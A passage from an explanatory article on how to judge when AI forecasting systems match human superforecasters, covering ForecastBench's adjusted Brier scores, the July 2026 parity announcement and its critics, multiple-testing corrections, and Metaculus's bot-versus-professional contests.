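on which perfect foresight scores 100% and constant answers of 50% score 50%. A straight line through the Brier scores gave parity in March 2027. A straight line through the same results on the new scale gave May 2027, because taking a square root bends a straight line. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was straighter on one scale than on the other. Their intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fit, to a small number of leading models over about two years.

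The difference is only two months because the lines had a short distance to go. The choice matters more over longer periods. If AI systems kept improving by 0.015 points a year, they would forecast perfectly in less than seven years, so their improvement has to slow at some point. The crossover will never happen if their scores level off before reaching the superforecasters' score.

The date also depends on which tasks count, as it did in the Policy Lab's forecasts for separate abilities. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues projected parity in June for one type of forecasting question, in August for the other, and in November for performance averaged across both. The average can reach parity last because different AI systems can lead on each type, and a single system that does well on both may take longer to arrive.

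### How ForecastBench works

These projections come from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, AI systems receive 500 questions about the future, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves have equal weight in the overall score.

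The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered none of those questions, so a plain comparison of Brier scores would favour whichever side had the easier set. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the adjustment that ForecastBench uses. For dataset questions, it splits the score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ into two parts and an error:

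$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how badly the forecaster does in general and $\gamma_j$ is how hard the question is. AI models that took part in several rounds connect the rounds, much as shared test-takers connect the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's price, so a forecaster who does badly on a question that the market also got wrong loses little.

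*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the market half of the superforecasters' score. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, which puts them 0.0173 ahead of the market.

### From projection to announcement

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had 0.131. The institute's researchers fitted a straight line and then updated it twice:

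| Projection published | Parity expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute made the announcement on 16 July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was four months before the date in the first projection and eight to ten months before the dates in the last two, but within all four intervals. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute said was a first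 for an AI system.

The announcement rested partly on a test for a difference, with the null hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute described all four as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But treating a nonsignificant difference as parity makes parity easier to claim when the data are poor. A p-value of 0.41 puts Cassi's score about a quarter of a standard error from the superforecasters' score, while 0.14 puts Google DeepMind's more than one standard error away.

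An equivalence test might have needed a wide margin. If the standard error were 0.005, as in the worked example, even an exact tie would have a 90% interval of ±0.008 Brier points, about half the gap reported in January. The institute cautioned that many of the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. "Likely" fairly describes Cassi's result, but the evidence for the other three entries is much weaker.

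### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the outcome, but most of its objections concern facts that others can check. Its main objection is that the institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed measure of human performance from 2024.

The institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This supports using the adjusted score to rank forecasters, but a reliable ranking of many forecasters can still misplace one group by enough to change the estimated crossover date. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of easy and hard market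 questions. Correcting for the mix changed their market score by only 0.0006.

The small number of questions is a bigger problem. Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on those 57 market questions. The 95% interval for their edge over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and this uncertainty alone adds about 0.004 to the standard error of their overall score. Cassi's edge was 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Its lead over the superforecasters on market questions is 0.0047, and if the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly −0.020 to 0.029. That range includes both a clear human lead and a clear AI lead.

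Comparing scores published on different dates adds another error. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench adds a constant to adjusted scores before it converts them to the index, and that constant had risen as the pool of questions got harder. A trend fitted to the published scores would mix this change with real progress, so evaluators should first recalculate all scores with the same constant.

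### Forecasting with the market price in view

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and some language models mostly repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention this problem.

Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index for market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so Cassi's result can't come from copying alone, though luck may have contributed. The institute's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

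Access to prices therefore doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits what parity means. Two forecasters who start from the same good estimate will get similar scores even if one has much better judgment, and many questions that companies and governments ask have no market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimated how much information forecasters add beyond the price across 25 ForecastBench rounds. Leading language models added close to nothing, and superforecasters added about ten times as much. The paper dates from June 2026 and covers general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle how much a specialised system like Cassi's adds.

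### One AI system against a crowd

The superforecasters are scored on their median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post called this unfair to AI and suggested comparing individuals with individuals or crowds with crowds. The leading AI entries have since come to resemble crowds. xAI's entry in the January results averaged eight forecasts by the same model, and Cassi combines different models.

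In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment says the comparison is unfair to people because only about eight superforecasters answered each question, under severe time pressure and without working in teams. Its own projects use at least 16, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts as news comes in. The human baseline is therefore the median of about eight superforecasters working alone. That is harder to match than one superforecaster and probably easier than a full team, so a system could pass one human baseline years before it passes another.

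### The best of 527 entries

By 11 August 2026, enough market questions had resolved to test 527 entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's earlier warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

The size of this effect depends on how many entries are close to the top. If ten AI systems are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.005 (an invented figure), the system with the best score will look, on average, 0.008 Brier points better than it is. With 527 equally good systems, it would look 0.015 points better, which is nearly the whole gap reported in January. Most of the real entries are far behind the leaders and many make similar errors, so the real effect is probably closer to 0.008. The effect also changes trend lines, because evaluators usually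 fit them to the record score at each date, and a system is more likely to set a record if it was lucky.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 527 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It puts the $m$ p-values in order, from the smallest up, and looks for the largest $k$ for which

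$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ results. If $q$ is 5%, on average at most about 5% of accepted results should be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Dominus used this procedure to compare each entry with the market price. After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi had an uncorrected p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017. The superforecasters also failed the corrected test, so Cassi's failure is not evidence that it is worse than they are.

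Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi because it already led the leaderboard, partly because of its results on the same questions. A clean test would use only questions resolved after the July announcement.

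The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, after talking to people at the institute, the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July announcement when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. He also cited the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. AI systems held five of the top ten places there in August, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. The Cup is useful evidence because people and AI enter the same contest, but with so many entrants, the top places again depend partly on luck.

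### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a contest that avoids most of ForecastBench's problems. In each season, a team of ten professional forecasters and many AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer some of the same questions during the same period. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck in the selection could not inflate the team's score in the comparison. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

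The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions it is

$$100\ln\frac{p_{bots}}{p_{pros}}$$

so −5 means that the professionals gave the outcome about 5% more probability, such as 63% instead of 60%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists the averages up to spring, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest on 1 December:

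| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is reconstructed from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead of 0.26 points. That p-value puts the lead 0.082 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.26/0.082, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval therefore extends about 6 points either way. The reported change since spring, 0.99 points with a p-value of 0.784, implies nearly the same standard error.

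The summer result therefore rules out a professional lead of 9 points, let alone the 18 or 20 points of early 2025, but it doesn't rule out a 5-point lead for either side. The spring result is stronger evidence for a match, although its score is further from zero. Its 90% interval of −4.3 to 1.8 passes an equivalence test with a margin of five points, while the summer interval of about −5.5 to 5 narrowly fails.

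In July, Good Judgment pointed out that the Metaculus professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, in which the professionals no longer led by a large margin. The earlier seasons also show how badly a trend line can fail. A straight line through the first four scores has the bots falling behind by another 3.5 points each quarter and never crossing zero, yet within a year the gap had almost disappeared.

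The choice of score matters even in a direct contest. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close. On an Elo scale, which counts only wins and losses, the professionals would be about 100 points ahead. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, which is very different from the result for the ten best.

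### When to declare a crossover

A trend line can suggest when to run a careful test, but the evidence for a crossover has to come from the test. After fixing the terms of the claim, including the margin, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test to declare that AI has matched people, or a superiority test to declare that it has passed them.

The evaluator also has to decide when to check the results. ForecastBench's leaderboard updates every night, and each update is another chance for a system to appear to match humans by luck. If the system and the humans are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of questions, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Good Judgment describes a premature celebration in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary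 leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters.

One solution is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. With ten systems each tested four times a year, each test would need a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real crossover, the evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many questions.

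The alternative is to use one set of tasks to choose the best system, then test that system once on new tasks, as Metaculus does within each season. The second test needs no correction for having chosen among several systems, only for repeated looks at the data. People should do the new tasks at the same time as the system, and for forecasting, the outcomes should still be unknown. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why earlier parity claims based on already resolved questions are weak. In one, a language model scored 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 on 177 questions, but the researchers had rescaled only the model's probabilities, and its search tool may have found articles written after the events.

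The crossover date is a range, from the last test that showed the system outside the margin to the first confirmed test that showed it inside. With an illustrative margin of five points, the Metaculus bots were clearly outside in the second quarter of 2025, when their whole interval was below −11. In spring 2026, the one-sided p-value for being within five points of the professionals was about 0.02. That is low enough for a single test, but not for one corrected for six seasons, which would require 0.008. The summer contest alone doesn't confirm the spring result. If the evaluator had planned to pool the two 2026 seasons, weighted by their precision, the bots' score would be −1.0 with a standard error of 1.6, and the p-value would be about 0.006. Under that plan, AI forecasters came within five points of the professionals sometime between mid-2025 and summer 2026. The bot team's interval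 was not entirely above zero in any of the six seasons, so the contest has not yet shown that the bots have surpassed the professionals.
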